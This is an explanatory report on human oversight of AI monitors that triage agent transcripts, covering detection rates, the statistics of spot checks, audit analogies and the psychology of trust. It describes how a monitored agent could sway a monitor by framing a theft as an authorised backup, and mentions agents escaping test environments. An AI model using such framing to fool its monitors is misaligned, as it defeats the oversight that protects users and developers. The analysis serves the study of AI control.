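# Spot checks, trust and deference in the human oversight of AI monitors

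## What does an AI monitor do, and what is left for the person overseeing it?

An AI monitor is an AI system that reads the actions or transcripts of other AI systems and flags some of them as suspect. These other systems are mostly AI agents, which use a language model to carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. A transcript is the record of one such run, including the instructions the agent received, the commands it issued and often the reasoning it wrote down. Agents produce far more transcripts than people can read, so developers use monitors for triage, which means reading the transcripts first and deciding which cases a person will look at. The overseer is the person responsible for what the monitor lets through.

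At the largest developers, people already read very few of the transcripts. On the internal platform that Anthropic staff use most, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the company's reports that the platform produces between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, so people read about one in every one to two million. It also infers that between one and ten of every 100,000 internal coding runs at OpenAI were escalated for review. An overseer in that position relies on the monitor's output for nearly every case and has only a handful of verified cases for judging whether that is wise.

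### From an action to a person's desk

When an agent takes an action, such as deleting a file or sending data to an outside server, a monitor reads that action or the whole transcript and gives it a score. The monitor is usually another language model with written instructions on what to look for. The score can be a graded level of suspicion or a yes or no. Cases above a threshold are flagged and the rest are cleared. Usually, no person sees the cleared cases.

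Flagged cases often pass through more software before a person sees them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a lab's pipeline in which AI monitors come first, a second step filters and summarises their output, and a small team then reads tens of runs a week. Because these stages are in series, a bad case reaches a person only if every earlier stage passes it on.

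Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview reports that a second stage of the company's monitoring pipeline discarded 95% of the flags from one monitor. Researchers read on the order of 50 runs a week from those the pipeline surfaced. Twice during the model's internal use, an agent mass-deleted computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither got through the rest of the pipeline. Anthropic said this was probably because the later filter focused on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour.

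The same funnel also works for searching old records. When Anthropic looked for past incidents in which its models had reached the internet during tests, a first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed.

### Monitors that block and monitors that read afterwards

Some monitors judge an action before it runs, such as the classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code used to ask its user for permission at each risky step, and users said yes 93% of the time. In "auto mode", the classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules immediately allow harmless steps, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. Everything else goes to a fast filter, which answers yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter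 flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons at length before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's prose, so that the agent's arguments cannot influence its decisions. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal with the reason and looks for a safer route. The system stops and asks the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. The user therefore sees few of the blocked actions and hardly any of the allowed ones. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans since August 2026.

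Other monitors read transcripts after the fact. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how this works at Anthropic and OpenAI, the only two companies GovAI knows to have published anything on the subject. Separate AI models read what the companies' internal agents have done and flag suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide how to respond. GovAI adds that outsiders cannot judge how well the whole arrangement works from the companies' published tests, which use constructed transcripts.

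An offline monitor has more time and context to work with. Anthropic's offline monitor can read the agent's written reasoning, which the auto mode classifier is not given. But an offline monitor reviews an action only after it has happened. In one OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues recount, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run didn't end until about two and a half hours after that. Offline monitoring suits harm that people can undo, or harm small enough that learning about the misconduct matters more than preventing it.

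Some systems both intervene and alert a human. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to break out of a test environment, ends the task and immediately alerts a human.

### One week of 100,000 transcripts

Suppose that in one week, agents produce 100,000 transcripts, of which 200 are bad, meaning that they contain the misconduct the monitor is meant to find. The monitor flags 200 transcripts, of which 150 are bad, and clears the other 99,800, of which 50 are bad.

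| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Cleared | 50 | 99,750 | 99,800 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad, which here is 200 in 100,000, or 0.2%. The 50 bad transcripts the monitor cleared are misses, and the 50 harmless ones it flagged are false alarms.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad, here 150 of 200, or 75%. Recall is the share of all bad cases that the monitor flags, also 150 of 200, or 75%. The two figures are equal only because this monitor flags exactly as many transcripts as there are bad ones. The elusion rate is the share of cleared cases that are bad, here 50 of 99,800, or about 0.05% (roughly one in 2,000).

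A monitor can have a low elusion rate and still have mediocre recall. This week, only one cleared transcript in 2,000 was bad, yet the monitor missed a quarter of the misconduct. The first figure sounds reassuring, but when bad cases are rare to begin with, they will be rare among the cleared cases even if the monitor is poor. A monitor that flagged nothing at all would have had an elusion rate of 0.2%.

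Developers often also report the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. In the example it is 50 of 99,800, again about 0.05%, even though a quarter of the flags are wrong. A small false positive rate therefore doesn't mean that flags are nearly always right, which is what high precision would mean.

The example is kinder than real life in two ways. Its table lists the misses, whereas a real overseer does not know that there are 50 of them or where they are. It also has no later filter. If a second stage discarded 95% of the 200 flags, as Anthropic's did with one monitor's output, ten transcripts would reach a person. Even if all ten were bad, the overseer would see 5% of the week's misconduct, from a monitor with a recall of 75%. (One transcript can of course lead an investigator to others like it.)

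Real systems also leave some activity unmonitored. In April, Anthropic's pipeline monitored only a sample of certain kinds of traffic, though the company widened its coverage in August. Transcripts that no monitor has read are neither flagged nor cleared, and none of these rates includes them.

### What the overseer still decides

Someone has to set the threshold. Suppose a lower threshold in the example flags 1,000 transcripts and catches 180 of the 200 bad ones. Recall rises to 90%, but precision falls to 18%, because 820 of the flagged transcripts are false alarms that the reader also has to check. The right threshold depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are and how many hours are available for reading.

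Auto mode's published figures show the same trade-off in a working product. On its own, the fast filter blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a small set of 52 real cases. Adding the slower second check cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous ones missed to 17%. Anthropic judged this a large improvement for users who would otherwise switch off all checks, and arguably worse for anyone who reviews each action carefully. It is unclear how many people do review carefully. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in the company's later trial, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than human approvers did. Overseers do not always know how their changes affect the trade-off. Anthropic's April update says that staff regularly changed the second-stage filters of the offline pipeline without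 measuring the effect on recall.

The overseer also chooses which cases to verify, and that choice limits what the checking can reveal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) assigns human owners the separate jobs of judging flagged cases to estimate false alarms and reading a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses. An overseer who worked through all 200 flags in the example would learn the monitor's precision exactly but nothing about the 50 misses, which are all among the unflagged cases.

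How the overseer picks the cases also matters. In a spot check, a person verifies one or a few cases chosen without a sampling plan, such as the top item in the queue or a transcript that looked odd. An audit sample is a set of cases drawn by a stated random rule, so that the overseer can generalize the result to the rest. A planted case is a test case with a known answer, mixed into real work. For example, airport security in the United States projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images.

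The overseer also has to decide when to stop checking. However they pick the cases, they end up accepting the monitor's verdict on all the cases they don't check. In the example, an overseer who reads 50 transcripts accepts the verdict on the other 99,950. The monitor has no rule that settles when checking should stop, and a person can stop without noticing that they have made a decision.

The human reviewer's judgement can still be wrong. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the monitor's correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for too long.

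### Trust, deference and the single good check

Trust is the overseer's belief about how reliable the monitor is, and deference is acting on the monitor's verdict without examining the case. The two often occur together, but an overseer with 100,000 flags and time to examine 50 defers on the rest whether or not they trust the monitor, and a cautious overseer may trust it highly and still examine cases. Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the monitor is right on the kind of case at hand. In the example, a calibrated overseer would trust a clearance, which is wrong once in 2,000 times, more than a flag, which is right three times in four.

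An approval rate alone is a poor measure of deference. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably harmless, so a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they read plans and skim prompts.

People who examine a case can also miss the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents at coding tasks, distinguishes how people perceive their oversight, how they carry it out, and how effective it is. Participants usually did some checking of their own, but in many cases nothing they tried could have revealed the defect hidden in the agent's code. Their confidence stayed flat from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied considerably. By the definition above, they were not deferring,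 because they did check the work, but they checked it badly and were satisfied with their checks.

Researchers who study automation have named several ways oversight weakens. Automation bias is relying on an automated verdict instead of looking for evidence oneself. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants. Alarm fatigue is responding more slowly or weakly to alarms after many false ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, group automation bias and complacency with "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. They argue that long use of automated systems weakens the skills needed for oversight.

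They describe a gradual decline in checking. A sharper hypothesis is that the overseer verifies one case, finds the monitor right, and from then on accepts its verdicts. Let c₀ be the share of cases an overseer examines before confirming any verdict, c₁ the share after confirming one, and c₂ the share after confirming two. This hypothesis predicts a large drop from c₀ to c₁ and much smaller drops afterwards, whereas a gradual decline would not include an unusually large first drop.

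An experimenter could test this by confirming one verdict for some overseers, giving others the same work without the confirmation, and counting how many later cases each group opens. A steep fall in the first group alone would support the hypothesis. The support would be stronger if those overseers also missed more planted errors, since one confirmed verdict is some evidence that the monitor is reliable and might justify checking slightly less. It would be especially strong if overseers who confirmed one flag then stopped opening cleared cases, because a correct flag gives almost no information about how often the monitor misses problems.

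Several results would count against the hypothesis. Both groups might check less over time at the same rate, which would point to tiredness or time pressure. Overseers might report more trust after the spot check goes well but still examine as many cases as before. Or they might have deferred to the monitor from the start, in which case the check could not have caused their deference. This last possibility is plausible at the volumes Anthropic reports, because overseers would have time to read only a small fraction of the cases. The hypothesis can then apply only to cases that an overseer has time to open but doesn't.

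The companies' own records do not settle the matter. Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published test of the human reviewers behind AI monitors comparable to the tests of the monitors themselves. Research on older machinery goes back much further, to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial process control and observed that the more a system automates, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions that applying this observation to software agents is so far an analogy that nobody has measured.

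## How much can one verified case show about a monitor?

Suppose an overseer who knows nothing about a monitor picks one of its verdicts at random, investigates the transcript and finds that the monitor was right. How accurate they should now think the monitor is depends on what they believed before. Statisticians describe that earlier belief with a prior, which here is a probability distribution over the monitor's possible accuracies. A common prior for someone who knows nothing is the uniform one, which treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely and so gives an expected accuracy of 50%.

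A monitor with accuracy a gives a correct verdict with probability a, so one correct verdict reweights each possible accuracy in proportion to a. A flat prior distribution then becomes one with density 2a and mean 2/3. After n correct verdicts in a row, the density is (n+1)aⁿ and the expected accuracy is (n+1)/(n+2). Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out this formula, the rule of succession, in the eighteenth century. The result equals the fraction of correct verdicts the overseer would get by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to the actual record.

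The first confirmed verdict raises the monitor's expected accuracy from 1/2 to 2/3, the second raises it to 3/4, and the third to 4/5, so each adds less than the one before. An overseer who relaxes more after the first than after the second is therefore not necessarily making a mistake. But after one confirmed verdict, the overseer should still expect one verdict in three to be wrong, and the chance that the monitor is more than 90% accurate has risen only from 10% to 19%.

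### How many clean checks rule out a given error rate

Another method uses no prior and finds the error rates that would make the observed run of clean checks unlikely. If the monitor errs with probability p, n random checks are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this would happen only one time in twenty. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

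| Clean checks in a row | Expected accuracy, uniform prior | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 95% |
| 2 | 75% | 78% |
| 10 | 91.7% | 26% |
| 59 | 98.4% | 5% |
| 299 | 99.7% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 99.97% | 0.1% |

After one clean check, the upper limit on the monitor's error rate is 95% (at 95% confidence), because a monitor that is wrong 95% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing one check. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires 2,995 clean checks. At 50 transcripts a week, roughly what Anthropic's researchers were reading in April, that would take 60 weeks, and the monitor would have to stay the same throughout.

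For larger samples, the limit is about 3/n, because the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, which reduces the equation to np ≈ 3. Doctors call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples above 30 to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero. By this rule, a surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out only rates above about 3%.

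These figures assume that the overseer draws cases at random, that the cases are independent, and that the overseer judges each one correctly. Spot checks often break the first assumption. The top item in a queue usually has the highest suspicion score, so if it turns out to be real misconduct, the overseer learns mostly about the monitor's highest-scoring flags. Ten flags on the same malfunctioning agent break the second assumption, because if the monitor is right about one, it is probably right about all ten.

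### What the overseer knew beforehand

The uniform prior is only one way to represent ignorance, and the choice of prior matters a great deal when the overseer has seen no errors. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compared several priors meant to express ignorance. Depending on the prior, the upper limit on the error rate ranged from almost zero to 24% after ten clean trials, and still ranged from almost zero to 1.8% after 167.

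The lowest limits came from U-shaped priors, which put most of the probability near 0% and near 100%. Someone with such a prior thinks the monitor either nearly always works or nearly always fails, so one success makes them almost certain that it nearly always works. With an extreme U-shaped prior (a beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.01), a single correct verdict raises the expected accuracy from 50% to 99%. Whether one check can justify near-total trust therefore depends on whether the overseer has good reason to rule out middling accuracy.

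Most overseers already have some evidence about the monitor, such as its results in the developer's own tests. When that evidence is substantial, a single check hardly changes their estimate of the monitor's accuracy. For example, if an overseer gives the tests the weight of 100 cases with 95 correct, one more correct verdict raises the expected accuracy from 95% to 95.05%.

Winkler and colleagues recommend using all available information and considering the whole range of possibilities, because a deliberately pessimistic figure can backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives. If the test's false positive rate was 3 in 13,000, the upper limit given by the rule of three, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. Using everything they knew about the test, Winkler and colleagues estimated that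 chance at 5.3%, almost three times as high.

The same thing can happen with a monitor. In the example week of 100,000 transcripts, the monitor catches 150 of the 200 bad ones. Suppose the overseer has seen it check 2,000 harmless transcripts without a false alarm. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.15% on the false positive rate. If the overseer adopts that limit to be cautious, they will conclude that a new flag has a 50% chance of being right, when the real figure is 75%, and they will take flags less seriously than they should.

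### Checking a flag and checking a clearance

Overall accuracy is not very useful to estimate when misconduct is rare. The example monitor gives the right verdict on 99.9% of transcripts, but a monitor that never flagged anything would be right on 99.8%. The overseer therefore has to look at flags and clearances separately.

Verifying a flag gives evidence about precision but reveals little about misses. If the overseer starts with a uniform prior over precision and the flag is correct, they should expect two flags in three to be correct. Suppose a second monitor flags only 20 transcripts in the week, 15 of them bad. It has the same 75% precision as the example monitor, so a randomly chosen flag from either is equally likely to be correct. But the example monitor catches 75% of the misconduct, and the second catches 7.5%. A correct flag shows that a monitor can catch some misconduct, but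 it doesn't help the overseer tell these two apart.

Checking a cleared transcript gives some evidence about misses, but one check is extremely weak evidence. In the example, a random transcript cleared by the working monitor is harmless 99.95% of the time, compared with 99.8% for a monitor that never flags anything. A harmless result is therefore only 1.0015 times as likely under the working monitor as under the useless one. An overseer who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that the monitor works at 50.04%. It would take about 1,500 harmless results in a row to bring the odds that it works to ten to one.

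Finding a bad transcript among the cleared ones is much more informative. The useless monitor is four times as likely as the working one to produce that result, so a single miss moves even odds to four to one that the monitor is useless. Random checks of cleared cases rarely find a miss, however, so they nearly always give the overseer only very slight evidence that the monitor works. Testing the monitor on a transcript already known to be bad would distinguish the two far more efficiently, since the working monitor flags 75% of such transcripts and the useless one flags none.

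### Why recall looks perfect when people verify only flags

Medical researchers ran into this problem long ago with screening tests. Doctors send patients who test positive for a biopsy and send most of the others home, so nobody finds out how many of the others were ill. Researchers call the resulting error partial verification bias. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* reports that leaving out the unverified patients makes sensitivity (the medical term for recall) look too high and specificity (the share of healthy people the test clears) look too low.

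*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a worked example. A clinic scans 500 people, and 100 have abnormal results. Of these 100, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

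But the 40 biopsies stand for 400 people, so the 5 missed cancers stand for about 50. By the same reasoning, the 50 detected cancers stand for about 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

An overseer who reads only flags is worse off than this clinic. The monitor caught every bad transcript they know of, so the monitor's apparent recall is 100%, as it would be for any monitor with at least one correct flag. No statistical correction can fix this, because it would need a person to have checked at least some of the cleared transcripts, so that those results could be scaled up to the rest.

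Verifying a few clearances makes the correction possible but leaves it very unstable. In Cronin and Vickers's example, the corrected sensitivity is 100% if the 40 biopsies find no missed cancers and 87% if they find one. They also found a published study of cervical cancer screening that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The study had found no missed cases, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%. In their simulations of a screening study with 5,000 people, of whom 10% had their result verified, the corrected estimates varied about as much as those from a fully verified study of 100 people.

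Monitoring is harder still, because bad cases are much rarer. Suppose the overseer in the example verifies all 200 flags and reads 1,000 random clearances. The monitor's true recall is 75%, but there is a 61% chance that the overseer finds no misses and gets a corrected recall of 100%. If they find one, it represents about 100 misses, and the corrected recall falls to 60%. If they find none, the 95% upper limit on the elusion rate is still 0.3%, or about 300 misses, so they can say only that recall is probably above a third. A sampling plan that concentrates on the more suspicious clearances can give a more precise estimate.

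The correction also assumes that only the test result influenced which cases were verified. An overseer who opens a cleared transcript because a colleague complained about the agent breaks that assumption. Checking flags more thoroughly than clearances is also a problem. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. An overseer who investigates each flag for an hour and skims each clearance for two minutes is doing much the same thing.

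### The auditor's "test of one"

One test is sometimes enough, because a person who knows how something works needs fewer observations to predict what it will do. Laplace used his formula to calculate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow, given that it had risen every day for 5,000 years. He added that the odds are far higher for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

Financial auditors rely on this reasoning. A company's internal controls are the procedures that prevent or catch errors in its accounts, and some of them are software, such as a program that blocks payment of an invoice unless it matches a purchase order. Auditors may test such a program once, or once for each kind of transaction, and call this a "test of one". The program makes the same comparison every time, unlike a clerk, who may be inconsistent, so if it stops one mismatched invoice, it will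 stop the next one like it. The auditor therefore has good grounds for a U-shaped prior.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under paragraphs B28 to B33 of *AS 2201*, its standard on auditing internal controls, an auditor may conclude that a fully automated control still works without repeating an earlier test. This is called benchmarking. The auditor must have tested the control once to establish a baseline, and must verify that it has not changed since. The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must also be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them. The standard does not set the sample size at one.

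The standard also cautions that an automated control may depend on other files, as a program that calculates interest depends on a table of rates. Benchmarking suits controls that the auditor can match to a defined program, in software that seldom changes and has reliable records of when each version went into use. The auditor eventually has to establish a new baseline, and how soon depends partly on how much harm an error would do. A draft international standard, open for comment until 15 December 2026, takes a similar approach. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's audit standard-setter, reports that the draft clarifies when auditors may use evidence about controls from an earlier period.

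### Does a language-model monitor meet the conditions?

One test of an automated system generalises only if the other cases go through the same mechanism. An auditor can confirm this for an invoice program by reading its code. A monitor is also automated, but nobody can yet read a language model's weights and confirm that whatever made it flag one data theft will make it flag another that is worded differently and buried in a longer transcript. The monitor may even give different verdicts on the same transcript, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Developers can turn off most of this randomness, but that makes repeated verdicts on one transcript more consistent without providing any assurance about the next transcript.

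A company that runs its own model can, in principle, keep the monitor unchanged by freezing the weights and instructions and recording every version. In practice, much of what determines the verdict lies outside the model, in the prompt, the threshold and the later filters. Anthropic's staff were regularly changing their second-stage filters, and each change would have required a new baseline.

Companies that rent a hosted language model from a vendor have a further problem with benchmarking. PCAOB considers it especially effective for purchased software whose code the customer cannot alter. These companies cannot alter the model either, but the vendor can. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) warns that models, data, prompts and settings can change quickly, sometimes without visible notice. COSO is a committee of five accounting and auditing associations.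 Companies use its general framework more than any other to evaluate their controls over financial reporting.

Sound controls over changes and access are probably the easiest condition to meet. COSO recommends treating prompts as controlled settings, with a version history, formal approval for changes and a way to undo them. Access controls protect an invoice program because an outsider can't change how it compares invoices without getting into the program. But a monitor reads text that the monitored agent helped to write, so the agent can influence the verdict without such access, for instance by describing a theft as an authorised backup. Stripping out the agent's prose, as Claude Code's classifier does, reduces this risk, but the monitor still has to read the agent's commands.

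A monitor can go out of date even if it has not changed. PCAOB gives the example of a control that assumes a file will contain only positive amounts. The control stops working once negative amounts appear, even though the program is the same. The equivalent for a monitor is a new agent whose misconduct looks different from anything in the tests. Developers release new agents every few months, so this will happen often. The monitor then needs a new test, even if there are no known incidents. PCAOB likewise forbids auditors to infer that a control is effective merely because they have found no errors in the accounts.

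A single test case can show whether the ordinary software around a monitor works, though it can't show whether the monitor's judgement is reliable. An overseer can send one planted transcript through the system to check whether the monitor receives transcripts, whether a block stops the command, and whether an alert reaches the person on duty. One test is enough because these parts either work or don't, and they keep working until someone changes them. A failure is worth finding because it could affect every case.

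The judgement itself is better compared with the controls that auditors do sample. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, by the British audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, covers the methods of seven large audit firms. It reports that the firms test between 10 and 60 instances of a control that operates many times a day, and that most plan on finding no failures. Sixty checks without a failure put the upper limit on the error rate at 4.9%.

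That result would be respectable for a monitor's flags but nearly worthless for its clearances. In the example, an elusion rate (the share of cleared transcripts that are actually bad) of 4.9% would mean almost 4,900 missed transcripts in a week that contains only 200 bad ones. Auditors can use small samples partly because they can tolerate a failure rate of several per cent in a single control and then combine that control with other evidence.

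### What COSO recommends for generative AI

COSO's February 2026 guidance says that generative AI is probabilistic and can be confidently wrong, so organisations should treat its outputs as claims that need validation. It advises them to test a system before and after deployment, retest it periodically, and reassess it after significant changes to the model, the prompts or the data. The guidance includes AI that scans for anomalies, noting that "monitoring systems themselves need monitoring". Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) describes the change as a move from assurance at a single point in time to continuous monitoring, and says that "set-and-forget" does not work. Neither document gives a number for how often to check a system as its record builds up.

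One of COSO's illustrative cases shows how a good early result can mislead. A legal team uses AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. In tests, the system is very accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes. Anyone who had verified only one clean PDF would have had no reason to suspect the problem with faxes. The team starts sending doubtful faxes to a person, and later finds through its quarterly checks that a vendor's software update has made the results worse.

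COSO says human review should be proportionate to the risk. It can range from redoing all of the AI's work to checking a risk-based sample of exceptions, the cases that the system has singled out. COSO also distinguishes between relying on an AI system and merely using it. A manager who approves the AI's matches after looking only at its output is relying on it, and needs documented versions, a clear rationale for sampling and enough evidence that the control works. A manager who redoes the matching on all or some of the items is only using it, and needs less documentation.

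Sampling exceptions takes little work, but it is subject to partial verification bias because it leaves out the cases the monitor passed. Yet COSO wants organisations to track both precision and recall. In its example of an AI system that monitors expense claims, the system is retrained if either measure falls below a set level. To measure recall, the company would have to verify a sample of the claims that the system let through, or run the system on a test set in which the bad claims are already known. COSO recommends both sampling transactions and using test sets, but leaves the sample size to the organisation.

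## Why do people judge a system from a handful of cases?

One correct verdict is weak evidence about a monitor, but people often draw strong conclusions from evidence this weak, even when they have training in statistics. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1971), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, gave a questionnaire to colleagues at two professional meetings. In one question, they described an experiment on 20 people with a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. They asked how likely a repeat with 10 new people was to be significant as well.

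Respondents gave a median estimate of 85% for the chance that a repeat half the size would be statistically significant, and only 9 of the 84 answered between 40% and 60%. The right answer is about 48%. The first experiment had a test statistic of 2.23. If the true effect is exactly as large as it looked, a sample half the size should give about 1.58 (2.23 divided by the square root of two), just short of the 1.645 needed for significance.

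Tversky and Kahneman argued that people expect even a small random sample to resemble the population it comes from. They called this belief "the law of small numbers", a play on the law of large numbers, a theorem that guarantees the resemblance only for very large samples. An overseer who thinks this way takes one correct verdict as representative of all the monitor's verdicts.

People who hold this belief seldom find out that it is wrong. Another question described a doctoral student who found a striking effect in 40 animals, then repeated the experiment with 20 more and got a weaker result in the same direction. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, yet respondents most often recommended looking for an explanation. An overseer who found the first flag right and the second wrong might likewise ask what was odd about the second transcript, when the first flag may have been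 right by luck.

The 1971 respondents had nothing at stake. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) gave participants a financial incentive and found that they still exaggerated how often short runs of coin flips come out balanced. Participants also underestimated how reliably large samples come out close to half heads. If the same goes for audits, overseers take too much reassurance from one clean check and too little from 299. An overseer who feels nearly as sure after one check as after 299 has little reason to continue past the first.

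### Failures that most people never meet

Even people who reason well about what they have seen have trouble with rare failures, because most of them have not seen one. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, had 100 students in Israel choose between pairs of options with different payoffs. Half read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and learned the odds by pressing them as often as they liked, before choosing one to play for real money.

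One of the problems resembles the overseer's choice of whether to read a transcript. Reading it takes time for certain, while skipping it risks a rare but larger loss. In the problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons.

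The students who pressed buttons usually stopped early, after a median of 15 presses across both buttons. In another problem, one button gave 32 points a tenth of the time, and 18 of 25 students never saw it do so. On average across all the problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected chose to risk it, compared with 6 of the other 13.

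With a monitor the failures may be rarer still. Suppose a monitor gets one verdict in 100 wrong, and 1,000 overseers each check ten random verdicts. About 904 of them will see no errors (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). The other 96 will see at least one, and so will observe an error rate of 10% or more, at least ten times the true rate. Because a sample of ten can't show an error rate of 1%, every overseer who takes their own sample at face value will misjudge the monitor. Most will trust it slightly too much, and a few will trust it far too little. An overseer would need to check 69 verdicts to have an even chance of seeing at least one error.

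Researchers disagree about whether unlucky sampling fully explains why people underweight rare events. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) recount that Fox and Hadar attributed the effect to sampling error in 2006, but argue that people underweight rare events even beyond that. If sampling error is the full explanation, showing overseers a representative set of the monitor's failures should fix the problem. Otherwise, overseers will still give those failures too little weight after seeing them.

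People may judge a system from a handful of cases partly because they give recent cases more weight. Hertwig and colleagues could predict 75% of the students' final choices from the second half of their button presses, but only 59% from the first half. A failure that happens once in 100 cases is usually not among the last few a person checked.

### The expectation that machines are nearly perfect

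Some people may trust a machine before they have seen it do anything. Psychologists use the term "perfect automation schema" for the belief that machines, unlike people, hardly ever make mistakes. The term comes from three experiments in which nearly 275 students at Cameron University did a visual detection task with an automated aid or a human one. In questionnaires the students favoured the automated aid, but during the task they were more likely to disregard it than to disregard a person. The researchers proposed that the students had expected the machine to be nearly perfect, so its errors stood out.

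*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* divides this belief into two parts, high expectations and all-or-none thinking. A person can have one without the other. Someone might expect a monitor to be very good but still allow for some errors, or have no idea whether it is good but feel sure that it either works or doesn't.

The evidence for the schema is now mixed. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports that past research supported it and more recent research has contradicted it. The schema may also fit language models less well than it fitted older machines, since anyone who uses a chatbot regularly has seen it get something wrong.

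The schema and the law of small numbers lead to different predictions for the single-check hypothesis. Overseers who assume that the monitor is nearly perfect would open few cases from the start, so confirming a verdict could hardly reduce their checking. Overseers who read too much into small samples would open many cases at first, then stop after one or two good results. A month later the two groups might look identical, and only c₀, the share of cases they opened before confirming anything, would distinguish them.

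### When one case raises trust and when it lowers it

People can also trust a system too little after seeing it work. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. According to *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people in their experiments were especially averse to algorithmic forecasters after seeing them perform, even if they had seen the algorithms outperform a human forecaster. The 2015 paper's title attributes this aversion to seeing algorithms make errors.

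It is reasonable for an error to move trust further than a success does. Suppose an overseer expects a verdict to be right with probability p. The average of the two expectations they could have after checking it, weighted by how likely each is, must equal p. Otherwise the overseer could predict which way they would change their mind, and should have changed it already. So p times the rise after a correct verdict equals (1 − p) times the fall after a wrong one. At p = 95%, an error should lower the expectation 19 times as far as a success raises it.

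The total change in an expectation depends on how much evidence it rests on. The table gives each starting belief a weight, which is the number of earlier cases the belief is treated as coming from.

| Starting belief | Weight in cases | Expected accuracy before | After one correct verdict | After one wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No idea (uniform prior) | 2 | 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| It either works or it doesn't | 0.02 | 50% | 99% | 1% |
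| Nearly perfect, by assumption | 1 | 95% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Nearly perfect, from tests | 100 | 95% | 95.05% | 94.06% |

All-or-none thinkers become nearly certain after the first case, whichever way it goes. People who merely assume that a monitor is excellent barely react to a success, but one error halves their estimate. This asymmetry is probably the best way to reconcile the two literatures, because the same overseer could defer too readily for months and then abandon the monitor after a single miss, while reasoning the same way throughout.

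Algorithm aversion becomes a mistake when people reject an algorithm without considering what they would use instead. In the example week, the monitor catches 150 of 200 bad transcripts. An overseer who dropped it because it missed the other 50, and instead read 50 random transcripts a week without ever misjudging one, would find a bad transcript about once every ten weeks.

### What people infer from one answer

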